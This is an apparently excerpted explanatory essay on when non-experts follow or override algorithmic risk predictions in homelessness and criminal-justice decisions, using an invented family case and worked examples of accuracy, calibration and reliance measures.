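# How non-experts decide when to rely on algorithmic predictions in social decisions

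## The decision: a person, a case and a prediction

Public agencies often use statistical models to predict what will happen to a person or household, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or whether a family leaving a shelter will need one again. The prediction usually goes to a human decision-maker, who decides how to treat that person or household. These are social decisions, and they affect many people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges have access to risk assessment tools. Research on reliance examines how people use these predictions. In most of the experiments, the decision-makers are lay people, who have no professional background in the cases they judge.

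### The Marsh family

Take an invented case. Ms Marsh and her two children have spent five weeks in an emergency shelter. A local programme can pay part of a family's rent for a year. It normally helps families who, without that help, have at least a 25% chance of returning to homelessness within two years of leaving the shelter. A volunteer with no background in housing has to say whether the Marshes should get the money, and has this table to go on:

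| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Household | 1 adult, 2 children (ages 3 and 8) |
| Monthly income | $1,150 |
| Disabling condition | None |
| Previous residence | Rented apartment |
| Earlier calls to the homeless hotline | 2 |
| Model's estimate of a return within two years, without rent help | 30% |

Below the table is a short case narrative, an account of the family in ordinary sentences:

> Ms Marsh fell behind on the rent after the bakery where she works cut her hours. She takes two buses every morning to keep her son at his old school. Her aunt has offered the family a room for as long as they need it, though she and Ms Marsh have quarrelled before.

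The estimate is above the programme's cut-off, so it implies paying. The aunt's offer is context, meaning a fact that the volunteer has and the model does not. The offer could make the family safer than 30% suggests, or it could lead to a crowded room, another quarrel and a return to the shelter by spring. How much it should change anyone's estimate is a separate question. Offers like this one are usually hard to record in a table. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) describes family relationships as shaping qualities that are hard to quantify, such as resilience.

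Real experiments look much like this, but without the last paragraph. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 458 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose which of two homeless households should get a place in longer-term housing. The workers saw a table for each household but no narrative, and some also saw a risk rating of low, medium or high.

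### Where the 30% comes from

A model of this kind is built from past cases. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, linked the records of 75 agencies in one US metropolitan area with the call logs of its homeless hotline. They kept the 13,940 households that entered the system after the start of 2007 and left it before the end of 2012, so that each had at least two years of follow-up. For each household, they took 35 facts from its first entry, including age, monthly income, veteran status, disabling conditions and the number of calls to the hotline.

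Next they marked whether each household had come back, and about 28.6% had. Coming back is the target outcome, the recorded event that the model learns to predict.

Kube and colleagues used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each of which sorts households by simple splits such as income above or below some amount. The algorithm adjusts the trees until their sum tracks the returns in the records. It then uses the same trees to turn 35 facts about a new family into a probability of return. To test the model, the researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the households and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until they had predicted every household. Given one household that returned and one that did not, the model ranked the returning one higher about three times in four. Its estimated probabilities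 also added up almost exactly to the true number of returns.

The 30% therefore describes a group. If the estimates are as accurate for such groups as they are overall, about thirty of every hundred families with entries like the Marshes' came back, but the table does not show which ones. Among households whose first service was an emergency shelter, 43% returned, so the Marshes would be less likely to return than the average shelter family. A volunteer who has only the 30% figure cannot know that it is low for a shelter family.

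Kube and colleagues defined the target outcome, a household's return, as asking for services within two years of leaving, whether or not it received any. They wanted to measure need and not just the supply of beds. The choice mattered because 1,921 of the 3,987 returning households had called the hotline but never got a place in that time. But under this definition, a family that sleeps on a relative's floor for two years and never calls counts as a success. This could happen to the Marshes, since the aunt's room could keep them out of the records without giving them a stable home.

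Other agencies predict other outcomes. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, officials prioritise people for housing with a tool trained on 18,008 past assessments. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023, since updated), the tool weights the probabilities of several outcomes and combines them into a score from 1 to 10, so an 8 is not the probability of any one outcome. The 2020 version did not include homelessness among those outcomes. In 2025 the county added a homelessness measure, defined as any shelter use or contact with street outreach in the 12 months after the assessment, which happens to 31.6% of people. The department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that before the update the tool was not effectively prioritising the people at highest risk of homelessness. A separate model,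 described in the department's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, predicts an extended stay in a shelter. Someone could rank high on one of these measures and low on another, yet all of them could appear on a screen as "risk".

### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose the 30% is exactly right. The volunteer still does not know what to do. Liu and colleagues keep three things apart: the facts about a person (X), the decision (D) and the outcome (Y). A risk model estimates only

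R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of the outcome given the facts. To get from there to a decision someone has to add a rule, and the usual one is a cut-off: help the family if R(X) is greater than some threshold t. The threshold may come from the budget, or from a view about which mistake is worse, paying for a family that would have managed or refusing one that would not. Neither is in the data. In the Marsh case somebody chose 25%, and with 35% the same prediction would have implied a refusal.

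There is a deeper gap too. A cut-off on risk sends help to those who are worst off without it, and these need not be the people whom the help would benefit most. A rule aimed at benefit would compare

P(return without help) − P(return with help).

Suppose rent support would lower the Marshes' risk from 30% to 27% and another family's from 26% to 12%. Ranking the families by risk would put the Marshes first, but ranking them by benefit would not, and either ordering is defensible. Liu and colleagues point out that, in homelessness, predicting who returns is a different task from working out what different intensities of housing would do for them.

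Estimates from Kube and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. For one group of 1,561 households, the average predicted chance of return was 46% after emergency shelter and 39% after transitional housing, a scarcer, longer and more expensive service with case management. For another group of 374 households, it was 38% after shelter and 40% after transitional housing, so transitional housing appeared not to help them. These estimates are less certain than the plain predictions because caseworkers decided who got which service, rather than assigning services at random, and the households that got transitional housing may have differed in unrecorded ways.

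### Trust, reliance and agreement

Say the volunteer approves the rent money. Did the volunteer rely on the prediction? The approval alone does not settle it.

Reliance is different from trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) builds on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour that follows from the system's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording choices, but they have sometimes used one word for both. For example, the paper cites two experiments from 2019 that each reported on "trust", though one had counted how often people followed the machine's advice and the other had used a survey scale.

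Trust and reliance tend to move together, though loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire correlated with following an AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. An older experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite found that people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on any of them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people may also accept advice from a system they have reservations about. For example, the volunteer might have no faith in the model but approve the money anyway, because the programme has a rule and challenging it is tiring.

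Agreement is the trickier confusion. Imagine that the volunteer read about the three-year-old, decided on the spot to pay, and only then noticed the 30%. The decision matches the prediction and owes nothing to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that a simple count of matches cannot distinguish this sort of overlap from real use of the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the distinction into a formal definition. Let y^H be what the person would have chosen alone, y^AI what the system recommends, and a the final choice. The level of reliance is then

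γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

the probability of going with the system *given that the two differ*. Where they coincide, reliance has no defined value.

The rate of agreement with the model can be much higher than γ. Suppose a volunteer judges 100 families and initially agrees with the model on 80 of them. After seeing the predictions, the volunteer switches to the model's side on 5 of the other 20. The final decisions agree with the model 85% of the time, which could be mistaken for deference, but 80 of those 85 agreements existed before the volunteer saw the predictions. γ is based only on the 20 initial disagreements, so it is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

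This definition does miss some of a prediction's influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also reports that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely. If our volunteer leans towards paying, sees the 30%, and therefore never reads the part about the aunt, the prediction has changed how the volunteer decided without changing the decision, and γ doesn't measure that effect. I see this as a limit on what we can learn from choices alone, not as a reason to go back to counting matches.

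An override is a decision against what the prediction recommends or implies, such as refusing the Marshes because the aunt has a room. Overrides can also happen by coincidence. A volunteer who refuses every family with a working parent will sometimes override the model without having considered its estimate. Judging whether it was a good idea to follow or override a prediction requires a separate standard.

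### Who counts as a non-expert, and why study them

A non-expert, or lay person, is someone with no professional training or experience in the kind of case at hand, so a radiologist on a housing panel is a lay person. The label refers only to expertise in the domain, which Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, distinguish from AI literacy, the ability to interpret what a system displays. A software engineer may handle probabilities well and know nothing about shelters, and a caseworker may be the other way round. Someone who once lived in a shelter also counts as lay, which is a little awkward because they may well know things about the Marshes' position that no training course covers.

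The most common reason for studying lay people is that they are easy to recruit. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay users or crowd workers, with about 309 participants per study on average. Samples of this size let researchers randomly assign people to different displays and detect fairly modest differences between them. The results are good evidence of how a display affects people who know little about the task and have little at stake, but much weaker evidence of how carefully people decide when the outcome affects a real family. About half of the 22 studies acknowledge limits of this sort.

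Researchers also use lay people as stand-ins for professionals, and I think the inference is weakest here. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether results from crowd workers would apply to judges or doctors. Pokharel and colleagues expect caseworkers' judgements to differ from lay ones because caseworkers deal directly with the people affected. They cite earlier evidence that caseworkers with discretion sometimes gave intensive services to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from them. Experiments on lay people can suggest what to test on caseworkers, but an agency can't use them to estimate how often its own staff will override a score.

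Lay people do make some of these decisions in practice. Jurors decide verdicts, and some charities let volunteers choose whom to help. Homelessness services offer a similar case with the VI-SPDAT, an intake questionnaire that produces a vulnerability score. According to Pokharel and colleagues, it allows "minimally trained assessors" to sort clients quickly. More than a thousand North American communities have adopted it, though its developer has since said that agencies should phase it out. Liu and colleagues describe the assessment as an hour-long conversation full of sensitive questions, so even a lightly trained assessor probably learns a good deal about the client that the score doesn't include.

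Lay participants are the right people to study for decisions like these, but the study's setting also has to match the real one. Jurors discuss the case with each other under a judge's instructions, while an online participant decides alone, in minutes, about a family that may be fictional.

### Three questions

The first question is when people like the Marshes' volunteer follow a prediction such as the 30%, when they set it aside, and whether they choose the right cases for each. The second is which facts in a narrative, such as the aunt, the bakery and the two buses, they treat as context, and whether using those facts improves the decision.

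The third question is how anyone could know their reasons. A volunteer who refuses the family may write "she has somewhere to go". That could be the actual reason, or it could equally be the first respectable one that came to mind when they had to fill in a box. Few experiments combine lay participants, full case narratives and written explanations, so some of the evidence has to come from professional caseworkers, and it may not apply to non-experts.

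## How accurate lay judgements and predictions are

How much the 30% figure could help the Marshes' volunteer depends on how accurate the volunteer's own guess would have been. The closest comparison comes from criminal justice, where researchers used public court records from Broward County, Florida, to test lay people and a commercial tool on the same defendants.

### Online participants against COMPAS

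US courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the Broward records and briefly described each one's sex, age, current charge and past offences. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years, and was told after each answer whether it was right. Participants were paid $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right.

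The average participant was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that individual scores ranged from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote among the twenty people who judged each defendant, which was right 67% of the time. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes that result as statistically the same as COMPAS's. It adds that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

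The college also contrasted the seven facts participants had about each defendant with 137 for COMPAS. Equivant, the company behind the tool, disputed this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

The fairer figure for the Marsh case is 62%, because the volunteer decides alone rather than by a vote of twenty. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018) that COMPAS beat individuals by a small but statistically significant margin.

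The vote and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants. Together with the two accuracy figures, this implies that both were right about 507 people and both wrong about 185, so they were right 73% of the time when they agreed. On the other 308 defendants, the vote was right 163 times and COMPAS 145 times, so a disagreement gave an onlooker almost no reason to side with either.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

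Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right, is only one way to score a forecaster, and it can be misleading. Suppose a model and a volunteer both estimate the chance that each of five families will return to a shelter, and only family A does.

| Family | Returned? | Model | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| B | No | 40% | 80% |
| C | No | 15% | 55% |
| D | No | 12% | 52% |
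| E | No | 3% | 43% |

Accuracy is the share of families predicted correctly when any estimate above 50% counts as a "yes". The model predicts no returns and is right about four of the five families, or 80%. The volunteer predicts four returns and is right only about A and E, or 40%.

AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only A had the outcome, so there are four pairs to compare. The model ranks A above C, D and E but below B, so its AUC is three out of four, or 0.75. The volunteer's AUC is also 0.75, because each of the volunteer's estimates is 40 points higher than the model's, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

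Calibration is how closely estimates match how often the outcome happens. Among all the families that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% return. Five families are too few to check this for each estimate, but the totals can be compared. One family returned, while the model's estimates add up to one expected return and the volunteer's to three. The volunteer ranks the families by risk as well as the model does but greatly overestimates their overall risk.

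Someone who answered "no" five times without reading anything would also have been 80% accurate. When an outcome is rare, predictions may be highly accurate only because "no" is usually the right answer.

Dressel and Farid's crowd ranked defendants by risk about as well as COMPAS. Bansak puts the crowd's AUC at 0.709, using the share of the twenty participants who said "yes" as the estimate, and a news report in the AI Incident Database puts COMPAS's at 0.70. The crowd's estimates were poorly calibrated, with too many near 0% or 100%. Vote shares tend to be too extreme. If all twenty people think the risk is 60%, for example, all twenty answer "yes" and the share is 100%.

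Bansak also computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not), where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.240. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, and an estimate of 48% for every defendant would have scored about 0.250, so the crowd's vote shares were barely more informative than giving everyone the same estimate. Two statistical models that Bansak built from the same seven facts did reliably better. Bansak grants that Dressel and Farid never offered the vote shares as probabilities. But a rule like the rent programme's 25% cut-off needs a probability, and vote shares are a poor way to estimate one.

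### Harder conditions for lay people

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reran the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* with 645 online participants, who each made 50 predictions. Participants now chose a probability from a 30-point scale and earned more money for better Brier scores. The researchers varied how common the outcome was, whether participants learned the result after each answer, and how much they read about each person.

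They first used the same 1,000 Broward defendants to test predictions of a new arrest for any crime and a new arrest for a violent one. The table gives each forecaster's accuracy. The last row is calculated from the base rates, meaning how common each outcome was.

| Forecaster | Any arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
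| Participants with feedback, last ten answers | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own regression model | 68% | 89% |
| "No" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

In the first column, people and COMPAS are nearly tied, as in Dressel and Farid's study. In the second, people without feedback were far less accurate than someone who always said "no" would be. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the 11% base rate, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. COMPAS's 89% accuracy in that column is no better than always saying "no".

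To vary how much information participants received, Lin and colleagues used a second tool, the LSI-R, and records from two other states. In one, 29% of 311 people under correctional supervision had a new arrest. In the other, 9% of 1,954 people on probation went back to prison or jail. Some participants read only a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others read a paragraph with a sentence on each of ten risk factors, including employment, friends and drug or alcohol use.

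The longer descriptions barely changed people's accuracy or their ranking but improved the regression model's ranking, so the gap widened. Lin and colleagues then measured the share of reoffenders in the half that each forecaster ranked as riskiest, which would be 50% for a random ranking. In the probation records, with the longer descriptions, that half included 58% of reoffenders for participants, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the regression model. In the other state, the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66% respectively.

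The experiment can't show that stories don't help lay people, because the sentences came from the tool's own scoring categories and the models had the same facts in numerical form. The paragraphs contained no context like the aunt's spare room. They were also tidier than a real case file. Holsinger and colleagues list other information a court might hear, from self-esteem to a victim's statement, much of it irrelevant to risk and some of it prejudicial.

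### Why immediate feedback flatters lay judgement

Lin and colleagues borrow a distinction between "kind" learning environments, in which people see the result of each judgement immediately, and "wicked" ones, in which the result comes late or never. An experiment with fifty rounds and instant results is a very kind environment. A participant who starts by predicting violence for half the defendants soon learns that these predictions are nearly always wrong, and makes fewer of them. Lin and colleagues saw this shift in the participants who got feedback.

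These participants mainly learned how common the outcome is. Knowing this corrects estimates that are all too high, like the volunteer's for the five families, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone better at telling a risky case from a safe one. It also explains why feedback led to an improvement of 23 points for violent arrests but only 2 for arrests of any kind. The base rate for arrests of any kind was 48%, so people who say "yes" half the time already predict these arrests about as often as they occur.

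So feedback can't be the main reason for Dressel and Farid's original result, although critics relied heavily on that explanation. The even base rate and the short list of strong predictors probably contributed more. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reported a similar interpretation, that non-experts can compete with algorithms when someone points them to the right facts.

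Holsinger and colleagues also doubt that the participants were non-experts. The task was titled "Predicting Crime", which may have attracted people with a background in the subject, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had one. The $5 bonus also gave participants a reason to look up the best predictors. If either happened, true lay accuracy is lower than 62%.

In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid defended giving participants feedback. They argued that judges and probation officers have years of experience, so participants with some training are a fairer stand-in for them than beginners. This argument has some force for professionals, though Lin and colleagues note that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced. It doesn't apply to lay decision-makers, so the results without feedback are the relevant ones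 for them. A charity volunteer doesn't get fifty marked practice cases first, and would have to wait two years to learn whether the Marshes came back.

### How predictable lives are

Predicting better than an untrained person means little if the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. The broadest tests use data from a study that has followed several thousand children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams used data from the children's first nine years to predict six outcomes at age 15, including eviction. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had been evicted, so a team could have been about 94% accurate by predicting no evictions.

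The Challenge scored entries by R² instead:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error from giving everyone the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average scores 0. Dressel and Farid's crowd, at 0.240 against a baseline of 0.250, would score about 0.04. No entry in the Challenge was very accurate, and the best was only modestly better than a four-variable regression designed by an expert in the field.

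In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study to check whether the original six were unusually hard to predict. They had more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

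Suppose an outcome happens to 30% of families. A well-calibrated model with a score of 0.03 would give most families an estimate between about 22% and 38%, so its estimates would provide only a little information about each family.

Some outcomes were far easier to predict, with an R² of 0.53 for household income and about 0.6 for the teenager's height. But the elaborate models rarely did much better than a regression on one well-chosen variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was 0.06.

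These results don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that small samples and missing variables must be ruled out before drawing that conclusion. Cantrell and colleagues had 2,121 families and looked six years ahead, while agencies often have more records and predict over weeks or months. On missing variables, Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge population register, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Other causes may be impossible to record on any form. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for such causes through long interviews with 40 families. Cantrell and colleagues draw on that work to warn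 that important events can happen between a prediction and its outcome.

Returning to a shelter is probably more predictable than most of the 484 outcomes. The homelessness model that produced the Marshes' 30% had an AUC of about 0.75, higher than COMPAS's in Broward County.

### Better than a lay guess, and often wrong

In the probation records, the regression model was clearly more accurate than participants, but most of the people it ranked as high-risk did not go back to prison or jail during the follow-up. Of every 100 people in the half that the model ranked as riskiest, about 14 went back. The figure was about 10 for the half that participants ranked as riskiest, and would have been 9 for a random half. A stricter definition of high risk would raise the model's figure but miss more of the people who did return.

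Bansak found that both the lay crowd and the statistical models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Dressel told Scientific American that courts should demand more than 65 to 70% accuracy from a tool that can keep someone in jail. Lay people seem to want higher accuracy too. In the survey *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction*, respondents guessed that such tools make fewer errors than they do, and would have accepted even fewer than they guessed.

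For the Marshes, suppose again that the 30% is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who reads it as "they won't come back" will be wrong about 30 of every 100 such families, and nobody working from the same table could do better. A volunteer who overestimates risk, as Lin's participants did, might say 55%. Over the 100 families, the model's Brier score would be 0.21 and the volunteer's about 0.27 (lower is better). The Marshes would get the money either way, because 30% and 55% are both above the programme's cut-off. But a volunteer who adds 25 points to every estimate would approve almost every family that applied, including those with a 5% risk, and the budget would run out. The volunteer should start from 30% and move away from it only if the narrative gives a good reason.

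## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Appropriate reliance means following predictions when that improves the decision and overriding them otherwise. A volunteer who starts from a prediction of 30% and moves away from it only for a good reason is aiming for this. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the prediction, and they need a standard for what counts as an improvement.

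Most experiments deal with the first problem by having the participant judge each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the prediction. Psychologists developed this design to study advice between people and call it a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simple measures. The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the prediction, including those that the person would have made anyway. The switch rate, which is Guo and colleagues' γ, counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the prediction. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right, so someone who switches only to wrong predictions can have the same rate as someone who switches only to right ones.

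When people estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (prediction − initial estimate)

Suppose the volunteer first estimates the Marshes' risk at 55%, sees the model's prediction of 30%, and settles on 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 55) ÷ (30 − 55), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it.

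The ratio doesn't show whether a prediction changed the decision. Here the volunteer's estimate moved by ten points, but the decision to pay stayed the same. An average of 0.5 could come from people who always move halfway to the model's prediction, or from people who adopt half of its predictions and ignore the rest. The ratio also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the prediction. For example, a volunteer who goes from 31% to 35% after seeing a prediction of 30% scores −4. The best weight depends on what the volunteer knows. It is 1 if the model is well calibrated and the volunteer has no information beyond what the model uses, but it is often lower if the volunteer has useful context.

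### Splitting the switch rate in two

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that depend on whether the person or the advice was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first judgement when it was correct and the advice was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

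The two rates have to be read together, as the experiment in the same paper shows. About 200 online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, before and after seeing a model's answer. Among those who saw only the answer, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. This means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to correct advice 30% of the time, almost the same as if they had switched at random in three out of ten disagreements. Relative self-reliance alone would have suggested that they were fairly good at spotting bad advice.

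Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the 30% as serious under-reliance is hard to accept. They chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, while participants were right 55.5% of the time before seeing any advice. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore it. After seeing the advice, participants' accuracy fell to 53.9%, and more switching of the same kind would have lowered it further.

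A second group also saw which words had most influenced the model. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the first group, but this increase was only borderline significant. They switched to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they distinguished correct from wrong advice slightly better than the first group did.

### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a person's first judgement and the prediction disagree in 100 cases. The prediction is right in 60 of them and the first judgement in the other 40. The person switches to the prediction in 45 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40. This person can be compared with someone who also switches 65 times but picks the cases at random.

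| | Person | Random switcher (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the prediction is right (60 cases) | 45 | 39 |
| Switches when the prediction is wrong (40 cases) | 20 | 26 |
| All switches | 65 | 65 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 65% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 35% |
| Final decisions that are right | 65 | 53 |

The person gets 65 answers right, 45 by switching and 20 by keeping their first judgement. (They also switched 65 times, which is a coincidence.) The random switcher gets 53 right, 39 by switching and 14 by keeping the first judgement. Both rely on the prediction equally often, so the 12-case difference comes entirely from the person's ability to tell when to switch.

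Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for someone without that ability. If a share q of the predictions is right and the person follows a share A of them, the expected share of right decisions is

A × q + (1 − A) × (1 − q).

With q at 60%, this comes to 40% + 0.2A, so every extra ten points of reliance adds two points of accuracy. The random switcher does best by following the prediction every time, which gets 60 cases right. The person in the table gets more than 60 right, and would have got 40 right by never switching. This is complementarity, meaning the person and the algorithm together do better than either alone.

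People can also reach the same accuracy while relying on a model in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a model that is right 70% of the time and people who follow a random half of its recommendations, which makes them right 50% of the time. One display leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90% and override only correct recommendations. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but only the first display helps people recognise the model's mistakes.

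### Two kinds of loss

Counting mistakes by type can lead to the wrong remedy. The random switcher makes 47 errors, 26 from following wrong predictions and 21 from rejecting right ones. Although more of the errors come from over-reliance, this person would do better by following the prediction more often. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but they lost most of their accuracy by accepting bad advice.

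Their solution is to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable each side is in cases of each kind, and must choose between the first judgement and the prediction. To apply this to the 100 cases, some assumption about the information is needed. Suppose that half of the narratives contain a fact like the aunt's offer. The prediction is right in 40 of the 50 cases without such a fact and in 20 of the 50 with one. Four scores then matter:

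- **Baseline (R₀):** always siding with whichever source is right more often gives 60.
- **Benchmark (R):** the ideal decision-maker switches in the 50 cases without a special fact and keeps the first judgement in the rest, which gives 40 + 30 = 70.
- **Benchmark at the person's reliance level (Rₘ):** an ideal decision-maker who had to switch 65 times would add 15 switches from the other group, which gives 40 + 6 + 21 = 67.
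- **Actual score (B):** the person got 65.

The framework divides the shortfall from 70 to 65 into two parts and expresses each as a share of what there was to gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

The person loses three cases by switching too often and two by switching in the wrong cases. The random switcher has the same reliance loss, but a discrimination loss of 14 ÷ 10, or 140%, which exceeds 100% because the random switcher does worse than the baseline. Telling people how accurate the model is might reduce reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires helping people recognise the cases in which the model is likely to fail, although Guo and colleagues accept that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

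The split depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If each case contained enough information to determine who was right, the benchmark would be 100, or 95 with 65 switches. The same person would then lose 5 cases through over-reliance and 30 through poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues used a generous benchmark of this kind in their main reanalyses because nearly every case in the data was unique. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a more cautious benchmark.

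Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. The original paper suggested that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements, so no display could have produced much complementarity.

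### When participants cannot know the right answer

The ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the prediction is, but participants in experiments often don't. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that the argument applied to the tasks in 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only seven gave participants enough information throughout, and another three did so in some conditions.

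A well-specified task has to state the available choices, the possible outcomes, and the score for each combination of choice and outcome. It also has to let participants work out how likely each outcome is, either by giving them a probability for the case or by telling them how common the outcome is and how reliably the prediction matches it.

For the Marshes, the choice is to pay or refuse, and the outcome is whether the family would return without help. Suppose that refusing a family that would return loses 3 points and paying for one that would have managed loses 1. If the probability of return is p, the expected loss is 3p from refusing and 1 − p from paying. Paying is better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. The programme's cut-off therefore implies that wrongly refusing is three times as bad as wrongly paying. At 30%, refusing loses 0.9 points on average and paying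 loses 0.7.

A volunteer who knows the 3-to-1 rule and knows that the 30% is well calibrated can find the right answer. Without the rule, the volunteer might reasonably treat both mistakes as equally bad and refuse any family with a risk below 50%, or might pursue a different goal. Researchers can create the same confusion by paying participants under one rule and grading them under another. Hullman and colleagues found that 25 of the 39 studies did this, often because they paid everyone a flat fee.

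The hotel-review experiment also falls short of this standard. Schemmer and colleagues made the scoring clear by paying participants for each correct answer, but did not tell them how accurate the model was. The model was 86% accurate in general but 50% accurate on the selected reviews, and participants had only two practice reviews from which to guess how far to trust it.

When the task is well specified, researchers can ask where a bad decision went wrong. Hullman and colleagues list four possibilities: a volunteer might start with a mistaken idea of how many families return, misread the display, adjust too much or too little to the new information, or form a sensible estimate and then choose badly. When the task is underspecified, researchers can't distinguish these errors from a volunteer's reasonable guess about what the researchers wanted.

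Contextual information makes it difficult to specify a decision problem fully. A researcher can hardly tell participants how much an aunt's offer of help lowers a family's risk if the study is testing whether they can judge that themselves. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating the participant's initial judgement as a second source of information alongside the model's prediction, as Guo and colleagues do. Researchers can then measure whether participants choose well between the two, and participants need not share the researcher's beliefs about how much such an offer matters.

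Under this critique, researchers cannot claim that anyone's choice was a mistake if the task was too vague to show it. A randomised experiment using such a task can still show that a display changes decisions, or makes them more accurate on average.

### A justified override that turns out badly

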